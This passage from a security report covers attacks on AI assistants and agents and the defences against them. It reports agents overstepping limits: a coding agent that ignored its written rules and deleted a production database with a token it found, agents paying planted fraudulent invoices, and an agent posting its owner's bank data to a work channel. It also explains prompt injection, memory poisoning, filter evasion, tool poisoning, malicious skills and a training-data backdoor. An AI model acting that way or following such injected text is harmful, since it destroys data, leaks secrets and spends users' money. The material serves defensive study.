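The researcher reported the flaws in late 2025. Microsoft fixed the memory writes that December and closed the font route on 5 March 2026. The researcher thinks the memory fix is probably more training and better blocking of hostile input. If so, the attack is harder but still possible. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), a public record of the leak, includes a US government assessment from March that lists no exploitation.

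According to Microsoft's documentation, its audit system, Purview, still did not record memory actions in April 2026. To find out whether someone had planted a memory, a company would have had to inspect what each user's assistant had stored. Even this inspection could miss an attack, because injected text could also delete memories.

PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)*, a vendor's summary of a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, reports that planted memories could persist until someone removed them, even if the user changed their password and ended all login sessions.

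### Agentjacking and the trusted tool

Coding agents pose a different problem because they can run programs. In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents, showed that an attacker could take control of coding agents with a fake error report, an attack it called "agentjacking".

The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, the page sends Sentry a report using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. The key only lets its holder submit reports, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. This design was reasonable when developers read the reports themselves.

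Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents that read error reports from Sentry. The attacker uses a public key to submit a false error and formats part of it to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. When a developer later asks a coding agent to deal with the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP connector, mistakes the attacker's command for the recommended fix, and runs it with the developer's permissions.

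In Tenet's tests, the command downloaded a software package that Tenet controlled. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* reports that the package checked for sensitive settings, measured the size of some configuration files and sent the results to Tenet. A criminal's package could have copied the developer's cloud keys and sent them out without using an image or font, because a program on the developer's machine can usually connect to the internet directly.

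Tenet's numbers measure different things. Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys would accept a forged report, of which 71 had websites among the million most popular. An organisation could be on that list without using a coding agent. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's package during tests that ended on 17 June 2026. Tenet also gives a success rate of about 85% across products including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. It cannot be the share of the 2,388 organisations where the attack worked, because that would be about 2,030 organisations. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reported that it was not yet clear whether criminals had used the technique.

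Sentry blocked one string of text from Tenet's test but declined to make a deeper fix, calling the problem "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry has a point, because genuine reports also come from strangers' browsers, leaving it no dependable way to recognise a forged one. Agents told to ignore untrusted data still ran the code.

The same weakness affects any tool that passes on text from the public, such as a support ticket system. The Clinejection attack on a coding tool's release process, covered under suppliers and packages, also began with a public bug report. An agent that reads public error reports shouldn't also be able to install new software on a machine that holds cloud keys.

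### Attempts in the wild

EchoLeak, Copirate 365 and agentjacking were researchers' demonstrations. The clearest evidence that hidden instructions are used more widely comes from advertising. The "Summarize with AI" buttons mentioned earlier opened links with prompts already filled in, which told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports about 50 such prompts, found over 60 days among AI-related links in email traffic. Real businesses, including a security vendor, were behind them, and some of the tools for making the buttons were free.

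These are counts of attempts. Microsoft notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. Still, if a finance director asks an assistant for advice on cloud suppliers, a planted preference could influence a contract worth millions without any data leaving the company. Many of the websites also host public comments, and an assistant that has come to treat the site as trusted may give those comments extra weight.

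Other attempts are plainly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security vendor Zscaler, describes a website posing as documentation for Python software. The attackers hid instructions for visiting agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, with a card or a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether. They placed this text outside the visible page and repeated it in the metadata that search engines read.

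Zscaler built a test agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models made the payment. No real money was at risk in the test, though Zscaler says it demonstrates real-world impact. The attackers' wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so they may have come from an earlier fraud. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the company suspects attackers keep the price between $1 and $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. A limit on each payment would do little to reduce losses if an agent could keep making small payments.

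A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for models to rank it as the official address. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Without the real address, one model accepted the fake when it was presented with other web pages, and another accepted it when it was presented alone. A fixed list of genuine addresses is a simple protection for a financial agent.

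Unit 42, the research group of the vendor Palo Alto Networks, has also observed hidden instructions on live websites. Its article opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the examples it reprints.

### What filters can and cannot catch

Most vendors' first defence is a filter that checks incoming text for signs of an attack. Filters are worth having because they stop copied attacks with little effort, and their alerts can reveal attempted attacks. When the researcher behind Embrace The Red retested one attack on the consumer version of Copilot, the product consistently blocked the document. A filter can also remove text that a human reader wouldn't see, which would have eliminated the hidden part of Zscaler's payment page.

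But a filter has to recognise an attack from its wording, and the attacker chooses the wording. Suppose a filter catches 95% of hostile emails and wrongly stops 1% of genuine ones. The manufacturer receives 2,000 supplier emails a month, so staff would have to release about 20 genuine emails each month. An attacker who sends 20 differently worded messages, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker may do better by testing messages on the same product first and sending only one that passes.

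Disguised instructions are harder to detect because the filter and the main model can interpret the same text differently. Reddy and Gujral list common methods, such as encoding the instructions as strings of letters and numbers that a capable model can decode. Ravia tested how small spelling changes, such as replacing an "s" with a "5", affected the numbers that one OpenAI system uses to represent a text's meaning. The similarity between the original and altered versions fell as low as 0.7, on a scale where identical texts score 1. That was lower than the score for two phrases on unrelated subjects. Ravia expected a language model to understand both versions equally well, but did not report testing this.

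Filters on a model's output have the same weakness. Copilot once refused to reveal its developer's instructions in English but printed them in German. After Microsoft blocked that, the researcher behind Embrace The Red got Copilot to reveal the names of its tools by asking for them in a structured document.

Encryption can hide an instruction from a filter that doesn't have the key. The encrypted text looks like random characters, which many legitimate files also contain. If the agent can run code and finds the key in another message, it could decrypt the instruction after the filter has checked the text. Checking tool results as well would catch some of these attacks, but not those in which each piece of text looks harmless by itself.

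Some hostile messages are identical to legitimate ones. Suppliers do write to say that their bank details have changed, and a fraudster can send the same words. No filter can identify the fraud from the text alone, so the manufacturer has to confirm the change through a contact it already trusts.

### Controls that do not depend on spotting the attack

A company can start by excluding outside text from searches that don't need it. Reddy and Gujral suggest that assistants use only internal sources unless the user asks for external ones. EchoLeak would then have failed, because a question about parental leave would not have retrieved a stranger's email. The accounts-payable assistant has to read outside email, but while handling each message it could have access to only the records of the supplier who sent it. A hostile supplier could then extract little beyond its own details.

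The software should also record where each passage came from and who could edit it, and keep that record with the text when it is copied. If the assistant copies a note from a supplier's email into the supplier database, the note is still the supplier's text. Marking outside text in the model's input helps somewhat, but Ye and colleagues' experiments showed that a passage's style can influence the model more than its label does. The record is more dependable when other software uses it, for example to block certain combinations of data and destination. This is information-flow control, covered with the other rules enforced outside the model. The record can also be used to show users which sources went into an answer. The retrieval software, rather than the model, should produce that list, because EchoLeak showed that an email can contain instructions for the model to leave it out.

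Chat windows should not automatically load anything from an outside address. Blocking images is not enough, since Copirate 365 used fonts. The safest option is to display answers as plain text with a small set of permitted formatting. If staff need links, the window can show the full destination and wait for a click, although a person may still click a link that contains stolen data. The software should apply these rules after it has interpreted the Markdown, so that unusual link syntax can't bypass them. Teams also need to test every place where the assistant appears, because Embrace The Red found that Copilot's content security policy varied between host applications.

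An allowlist of outgoing destinations limits the damage if something does load. Reddy and Gujral's comparison of defences, which involved no experiments, suggests that restricting outgoing requests would stop an automatic leak, while monitoring alone would not. That conclusion depends on a careful list, because EchoLeak's data left through a Microsoft address that was already on an allowlist. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* describes SearchLeak, a flaw that Microsoft patched in June 2026, in which Bing served as the relay. Entries should therefore be as narrow as possible, and someone should check whether any permitted service will fetch other addresses on request.

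Embrace The Red recommends another approach, published by Google and OpenAI, in which the assistant may automatically open only web addresses that a search engine has already indexed. An address containing a freshly stolen password won't be in the index, so the request fails. An attacker could still leak small amounts of data, for instance by publishing one page for each letter of the alphabet and having the model open them in the order that spells a word.

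These limits have to apply wherever the request starts. A company can restrict its own browsers and servers, but ShadowLeak's request came from the provider's servers. Buyers should ask which destinations the provider allows and whether they can see a log of the requests.

Embrace The Red advises that an assistant should save a memory automatically only when the user's own message clearly asks for it, and should otherwise propose the memory and wait for the user to approve it. The software has to enforce this rule because a model can mistake a request in a document for one from the user. The rule can still fail when a link opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in, since that prompt looks like the user's own message. The assistant should therefore show such prompts to the user and ask before running them.

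Companies that don't need memory can turn it off. Those that keep it should log every change and let staff review and delete entries. Microsoft suggests looking for past attempts by searching email and Teams messages for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". An agent that pays people, like the DAO's treasury agent, should get payment addresses from a separate list that it can read but cannot change, rather than from free-text memory, where one altered entry could redirect every later payment.

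## Accounts and permissions given to the model

Every connector logs in to another system through an account. If filters and display rules fail, or the model makes a mistake with no attacker involved, that account's permissions limit the damage.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Some agents act with the permissions of the person using them. Slack, the workplace chat company, promises that its assistant Slackbot shows people only what they can already access. Oso, a vendor of permission software, describes one way to do this with access tokens, which are strings that software presents in place of a password. The agent exchanges the user's token for one that works only with the system it needs. That system then checks the user's current permissions, so a user who loses access to a file can no longer reach it through the agent.

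An agent can act for a user or log in as the user. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) calls the first delegation and the second impersonation. Under delegation, the token names both the user and the agent, so an investigator can tell which of them made an edit, whereas under impersonation all the edits look like the user's.

Other agents have a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. This suits the accounts-payable assistant, because it has to answer suppliers when no clerk is logged in. Oso warns that teams often give such an account access to everything because that is easy to set up. Any employee who can question the agent may then be able to see anything the account can read.

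The least controlled arrangement is a shared token. Someone creates it for one job and leaves it in a file, and colleagues reuse it for others. The logs may then show which token was used for a request, but not which person or program used it. Criminals can also steal tokens from outside suppliers that hold them, as the section on suppliers and packages explains.

An agent that borrows a user's full authority can do harm the user didn't intend. WorkOS's *Delegated access for AI agents* (2026), an article from a vendor of login software, describes a senior engineer with full access who asks an agent to "clean up old resources". The agent deletes things the business still needs, which the engineer's permissions allow. Auth0, another vendor, points out that people use broad permissions selectively, while an agent that inherits them keeps them for every later task. For example, an assistant looking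 up an address for the finance clerk doesn't need the clerk's power to release payments.

### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper about an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare wanted the compiler its customers used to record usage statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory. That directory also held the company's billing file.

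The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs don't work. Having the compiler refuse that one file name would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and having it refuse the whole directory might block users with a legitimate reason to write there. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when Tymshare added the permission. Similarly, a company can make a safe agent unsafe just by adding a connector.

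Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority, which were the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources.

The accounts-payable assistant can become a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose supplier A emails a request to change supplier B's address. Supplier A has no right to edit the database, but the assistant does, so the assistant makes the change. The assistant is also easier to exploit than the compiler, which received the file name separately from its own code.

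Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply, and so could not send the debugging output there by typing the file's name.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's article, recommends giving agents capabilities, which are references that carry permission to use a specific resource. At the manufacturer, the mail software could verify the sender of each message and give the assistant a capability for only that supplier's record. An email from supplier A could not change supplier B's address, however persuasive it was. A criminal who took over supplier B's mailbox could still reach supplier B's record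 through the assistant, so the manufacturer also has to limit what the assistant can do with that record.

### The overlap rule

Most business systems grant permissions through roles and tokens, but a company can get much of the same protection from a simple rule. An agent's effective rights should be the overlap of the user's rights, the agent's own rights and the needs of the task:

Effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's needs

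The symbol ∩ means that a permission counts only if it appears in every set. ATH Protocol, a small project for authorising agents, uses a close variant in which the sets are what a service's operator has approved for the agent, what the user has consented to, and what the agent requests for the current task. In its example, an agent asks for permission to write orders, but the user has consented only to reading products and changing the shopping cart, so the token leaves out the permission to write orders.

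If the model chooses which permissions to request, an injected instruction can make it request all the permissions it is allowed. Ordinary software should therefore determine which permissions a task needs, based on facts such as the type of job and the verified sender.

The rule also covers agents that pass work to other agents. In Red Hat's demonstration, a user delegates to a summarising agent, which delegates to a reviewing agent. The token lists all three, and the document service allows only what all three may do, so each handover can remove permissions but never add them. Fortune (2026) describes the same principle for purchases. Authority passed to another agent keeps its reference to the original task and stays within the original limit. The retailer checks the signed authorisation at checkout, so a ban on buying holds even if the agent has broader access to the account.

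The accounts-payable assistant often works without a user present, so the manufacturer has to decide whose rights to apply. It could use those of the finance clerk's role. For the task of handling one supplier's email, the result might be:

| Permission | Clerk's rights | Assistant's rights | Needed for this task | Effective right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shared mailbox | All messages | All messages | This conversation | This conversation |
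| Read supplier records | All | All | The sender's | The sender's |
| Read purchase orders | All | All | The sender's open orders | The sender's open orders |
| Edit postal addresses and contact names | Yes | Yes | The sender's record | The sender's record |
| Edit phone numbers, email addresses and bank details | Yes | No | Sometimes | None; the clerk makes the change |
| Draft payments | Yes | Yes | For a matching order | For a matching order |
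| Release payments | Yes | No | No | None |
| Reply to suppliers | Anyone | Addresses already on file | The sender | The sender's address on file |
| Delete or forward emails | Yes | No | No | None |

The assistant can no longer edit suppliers' phone numbers because the clerk calls those numbers to confirm changes of bank account. Otherwise, a fraudster who controlled a supplier's mailbox could have the assistant replace the phone number one week, request a change of bank account the next, and answer when the clerk called to check.

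Automatic replies also become less dangerous because they can go only to an address the company already had. A message from an unknown sender would not open any supplier record.

AuthZed, another vendor of permission software, considers it reasonable to limit an agent to the rights it shares with its user, but warns that this model may not last when a deployed agent runs as a particular person. If the clerk moved to payroll, for instance, the assistant could stop working or gain a new set of permissions. Giving the agent the rights of a role avoids that problem. The rule also can't prevent mistakes within the shared rights, such as drafting the same payment twice.

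### A token for web domains deletes a database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. When it encountered a mismatched credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

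The agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to the rest of Railway's API. With one request that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the production volume, which held both paying customers' data and the volume's backups. The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old, and PocketOS spent the next day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

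Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab responded for Railway that customers could already create tokens restricted to one workspace, project or environment. He conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious.

Both may be partly right, because these narrower tokens restrict where they can be used. Abdelwahab describes granular permissions only for OAuth, a standard way to give outside applications limited access to an account. A token restricted to the production environment might therefore still have been able to delete the production database. A token for managing web domains should never have had permission to delete storage, and an agent working in staging should not have been able to read that token.

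PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. This list, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because it is just more text the model generated afterward. The incident shows, as Crane also argues, that a written rule is no substitute for removing a permission.

Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Railway's website had already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API had deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to the API too.

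### Confidential emails in Copilot

Companies can label emails as confidential and set a policy that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing them. On 21 January 2026, customers first reported that Copilot Chat was using some of these emails anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a coding error had exempted the Sent Items and Drafts folders from the policy. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

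Microsoft said that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. That answers only part of the concern, because the policy exists to keep confidential text away from the model even when the employee is allowed to read it. Once the text is in the model's input, an attack like EchoLeak could send it elsewhere.

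Copilot should not have had permission to read labelled messages in those two folders. Under the overlap rule, the user's rights still applied, but the separate limit on the agent had failed. The policy made exceptions to broad access, so when an exception failed, the broad access remained. A company can rely less on exceptions by keeping its most sensitive material where the assistant cannot search. Office365ITPros recommends a setting that hides from Copilot entire SharePoint sites, where companies store shared documents. The drawback is that staff can't use Copilot to find anything on those sites.

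Companies can also test the policy themselves. Office365ITPros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Microsoft had fixed the fault by then, and Copilot withheld the content. An administrator could place a similar message in every mail folder and repeat the question after each major update.

### Bank balances in a Slack channel

Shane Mac, chief executive of XMTP Labs, used two agents from SpaceXAI's Grok Bot service. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that one, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts, and the other, "Chief of Staff", was linked to his company's Slack. Mac believed he had kept his personal and work data separate.

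In a case that became public in October 2026, Mac's AI agent posted his account balances, building costs and regular bills in a Slack channel for his company's executives. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mac as saying that the agent had posted the report "As me". Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that colleagues could see it for about two hours.

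Explanations of the leak differ. Mac told followers that the agent had handled an ambiguous instruction badly, and Mint reports that it confused chat groups with similar names. According to Heute, the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with the agent that did, and the title "CFO" made the executive channel seem suitable. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer. These accounts could all be true, but none is a technical investigation.

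Read-only access prevented the finance agent from moving money, but it didn't keep the data private. Two agents that can message each other freely have the combined permissions of both accounts, which is the opposite of the overlap rule. The finance agent should not have been allowed to send bank data to an agent connected to the company's Slack. The Slack agent could also post under Mac's name without approval, which removed the last chance to stop the mistake.

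Even a single agent can leak data into a shared channel. Okta, which sells identity software, explains that systems usually check whether the person asking may read the data, but not whether everyone in the channel may. For example, a finance chief's agent could reveal executives' pay to junior analysts. According to the documentation for PromptQL's *Bots* product, a bot uses the permissions of whoever asks, but everyone in a shared chat can read its reply.

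Okta recommends calculating the overlap of all the recipients' permissions before releasing any data. In a large channel that overlap may be very small, so the assistant would often have to refuse or reply privately.

### Default permissions in Vertex AI

A company can also give an agent too much access by accepting a cloud provider's defaults. Vertex AI is Google's platform for building and running agents. According to The Hacker News (2026), Unit 42 published research in March 2026 that examined the account Google automatically assigned to each agent deployed on the platform.

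Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a test in which researchers deployed an agent with a malicious tool. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool contacted the metadata service, an internal address from which programs in Google's cloud can obtain their own credentials. With those credentials, the researchers could read all the data in the customer project's storage buckets and download private software images belonging to Google.

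The credentials also came with broad OAuth scopes, which set the services a token may be used with. These scopes covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not edit them. The agent couldn't read data in those services by default because it lacked another permission they require. Unit 42 still considers the scopes a risk, because they would not block the agent's access if an administrator later granted that permission.

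The test began with an agent that was already malicious, so it shows what an attacker could do after getting in, but not how they would get in. An attacker could, for example, publish a ready-made agent that a developer downloads and deploys without checking its code. The tested agent's account should not have had permission to read every bucket in the project. An agent that answers questions from one set of manuals needs access only to the bucket that holds them.

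Google changed the deployment process, described the accounts more fully in its documentation, and recommended that customers replace the default account with one of their own. But XM Cyber, another security vendor, reported two ways for someone with minimal permissions to take over similar accounts in Vertex AI. Google replied that the services were "working as intended", so customers should check and replace the default account without waiting for Google to restrict it.

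### Better permissions and their costs

Giving each agent its own identity makes its actions visible in the logs. *AI Agent Authorization*, the documentation for the open-source permission system OpenFGA, says a company can then revoke an agent's access without affecting the user's. Separate identities also add administrative work, because each one needs an owner and regular reviews. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces advice from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, recommends removing an agent's identity when its role ends. A company with dozens of agents will probably need software to track their identities.

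Short-lived credentials reduce the value of a stolen or forgotten token. In an example configuration from WorkOS, access tokens expire after five minutes and the whole session after one day. If PocketOS's domain token had worked this way, it would probably have expired long before the agent found it. But the deletion took only nine seconds, so a short lifetime would not have helped if the agent had received a fresh token with the same powers. Limiting what a token can do matters more, but it takes more work because someone has to find out what each task needs, and a permission that is too narrow will stop the task halfway. Teams can start with read access and add permissions when they find refusals in the logs that prevented real work.

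Agents that can read files may also come across passwords. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that the vendor NordLayer found a coding assistant had read a file of production passwords in ten sessions. NordLayer also found an agent using an API token to get around a connector that the company had restricted.

A credential broker can keep such secrets away from the model. *AI Agent Authorization*, a guide by the consultancy CloudZone, describes software that stores the tokens and checks each request against a policy before allowing a token to be used. The agent never handles a token. CloudZone warns that the broker becomes the most valuable target in the system. The broker also offers little protection if other passwords remain in files the agent can open, so the company should run the agent in an isolated environment that contains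 only the files for its task. The same principle applies to the private keys of crypto wallets, which are covered with the limits on wallet agents.

Test and production need separate credentials as well as separate systems. Abdelwahab notes that an agent, unlike a person, may not know the difference between "staging" and "production" when an API treats them alike. If the two use separate accounts, a mistake in staging won't affect production. But the company then has to pay for and maintain two sets of systems. It also needs realistic test data, and copying real customer records into staging would expose them to the agents working there.

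The last choice is how to prevent irreversible actions. Crane wants every destructive command to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as a reply to a text message. Railway chose to delay deletions. A delay has the advantage of not depending on a person's attention at the moment of the request, and people often approved unwanted actions in the study that Willison reported. But a delay uses extra storage and makes it harder for a company to erase data promptly. It also helps only if someone notices the deletion in time and the agent's account can't cancel the delay, so backups should be kept under an account that the agent can't use.

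A delay can't retrieve a leaked email, so disclosures and payments need a check beforehand. That check has to cover every way of reaching the same result. Mint describes a user whose shopping agent sent her a link for approval before charging a credit card. The agent bought a bikini without her approval because the purchase used store credit, which the check didn't cover. The manufacturer could make a similar mistake by requiring approval for bank transfers but letting its assistant issue refunds and credit notes without approval.

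## Suppliers, plug-ins and packages

A company can lose control of an agent's permissions even if it chose them carefully, because other organisations' software often holds the agent's credentials or runs with them. The accounts-payable assistant, for example, relies on an outside firm's tool to read invoices. An attacker who breaks into that firm may gain all the access the tool has.

### What an add-on brings with it

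A supplier's connector usually needs a token for the company's mailbox or customer database, so the company depends on how well the supplier protects it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol. The company may run the server itself or use one that a supplier hosts and can change at any time. A package is a bundle of code that developers add to their software, and it can run commands as soon as someone installs it. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

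An agent follows a skill with roughly the authority of a user's prompt, though people may think of the skill as documentation (The Hacker News, 2026). Unit 42 adds that nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to. Tools that look for malicious code can miss an attack written in ordinary language, according to the security vendor Snyk.

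Tool descriptions carry the same risk, since the model reads them too. Suppose the description of a currency converter contains an instruction to look up the customer's account first and include the details in the request. The model could then leak those details through a working currency converter, and a programmer who checked only the code on the company's side would find nothing wrong. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

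Help Net Security reports that a malicious package posing as an email integration copied outgoing messages to an attacker. Companies that run their own models also have to check the model files, which can contain code that runs when they are loaded. Researchers found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase would activate. The model otherwise performed normally, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the hidden behaviour.

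### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift, sold by the software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that handles sales enquiries. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records.

The thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers exported data on users, accounts, sales and support cases, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. People sometimes paste passwords into support requests, so a token for one system can give attackers access to several more.

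Austin Larsen said Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop. The number of confirmed thefts could be lower.

The attackers did not need to manipulate Drift's model, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attackers took refresh tokens as well as access tokens. Software uses refresh tokens to obtain new access tokens without a new login, so making the access tokens short-lived would have offered limited protection.

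Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. At first, Salesloft indicated that the campaign had not affected customers without a Salesforce connection. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Customers who had checked only Salesforce then had to check their other connected systems.

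### Harmful skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can operate a user's accounts and devices, and developers publish skills that extend it. In *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, the security vendor Bitdefender reports that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first week of February 2026 behaved maliciously. Crypto tools, such as wallet trackers and trading bots, made up 54% of the malicious skills. About 5% imitated Google Workspace tools, which office workers might install. Bitdefender had also detected OpenClaw in corporate environments hundreds of times.

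Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports a much lower count, with 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or 1.9%. The two vendors examined different collections and may have used different standards. A few people can also raise the percentage quickly, since attackers republished the same skill dozens of times under slightly different names, and Bitdefender traced 199 skills to a single account. Neither figure is the chance that a particular installation is harmful, because some skills are installed far more often than others.

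Many of the malicious skills ran hidden commands that downloaded malware. One that posed as a backup tool searched the agent's workspace for files containing private keys and sent them to the attacker without needing to download anything.

### Clean when installed

A review at installation can miss an attack that the author adds later. AIR, a security company, demonstrated this with a skill that offered to build web pages using Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill directed the agent to follow setup instructions on a website that AIR controlled. At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe.

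To make its skill look trustworthy, AIR also submitted it to a collection with about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. It was accepted after a few days. An Instagram advertisement then attracted marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the linked page with one that contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal's version could have read files or entered internal systems.

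AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed this figure and that AIR was launching its own marketplace for skills. There is better evidence for the method than for the figure, because the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed several skill scanners three weeks earlier. Trail of Bits also pointed out that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

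Criminals used similar timing in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under an almost identical name. The copied skills were harmless when they appeared in the skills.sh directory on 5 July. On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious command to a setup guide that agents would open only to install or start Paperclip. The command downloaded a program that checked more than 100 places where developers keep passwords and cloud keys.

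By 2 August, the directory showed more than 1.7 million installs across these skills. One user could account for many installs, so the number of victims is unknown. The companies running the platforms removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The same attacker had also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed malicious for three weeks.

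### From an issue title to a software release

An attacker can also tamper with a legitimate product by getting into the system that publishes it. Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers used another AI agent, based on Claude, to sort the issues, or bug reports, that people filed on GitHub. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, explains that any GitHub user could file an issue and that the sorting agent could run commands. The attack known as Clinejection used this agent to reach Cline's publishing credentials:

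1. The attacker files an issue with instructions in the title. The sorting agent reads the title as part of its prompt and runs the attacker's code on a temporary machine.
2. That machine can't change Cline's source code. But it shares a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the system that publishes Cline's nightly test releases.
3. The attacker's code fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine files, then puts altered ones in their place.
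4. The nightly release system loads the altered files, which steal its publishing credentials.

Adnan Khan, the researcher who discovered the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (published under the name adnanthekhan) that the credentials for nightly releases could also publish Cline's normal releases. The marketplaces for Cline's editor extension, for instance, tied credentials to a publisher, not to a single product. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs.

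Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline before publishing it on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. The next day, Khan forwarded a warning that stolen credentials were still valid, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all.

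On 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. Cline took about eight hours to release a clean version and revoke the token. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, concludes that the attacker had found Khan's test code before Khan published the flaw, and had used it against the sorting agent.

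The altered release did little damage. Henrik Plate of the security vendor Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that OpenClaw is not malicious and that the installation did not start its background service. But the attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

Cline now publishes npm releases without long-lived tokens, and each release has an attestation, a signed record of the source code and automated job that produced it. Plate advises users to watch for a product's attestations suddenly disappearing. An attestation shows where a package came from but can't show that the package is safe. The Paperclip attacker published a malicious package through an automated GitHub job, using the same kind of login without a long-lived token.

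### A fake trading agent and the keys on developers' machines

Some attackers invent a product. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a campaign that HP detected between April and June and reported in September. A website offered an AI agent that would trade crypto around the clock. The download included a genuine program signed by Microsoft, so the Windows reputation check trusted it. When the user opened the program, it loaded a malicious file stored beside it, which installed the Needle Stealer malware.

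Needle looked for seven wallets that run as browser extensions, including MetaMask, Coinbase Wallet and Phantom. If it found one, it closed the browser and replaced the extension with a copy that sent the user's password to the attacker.

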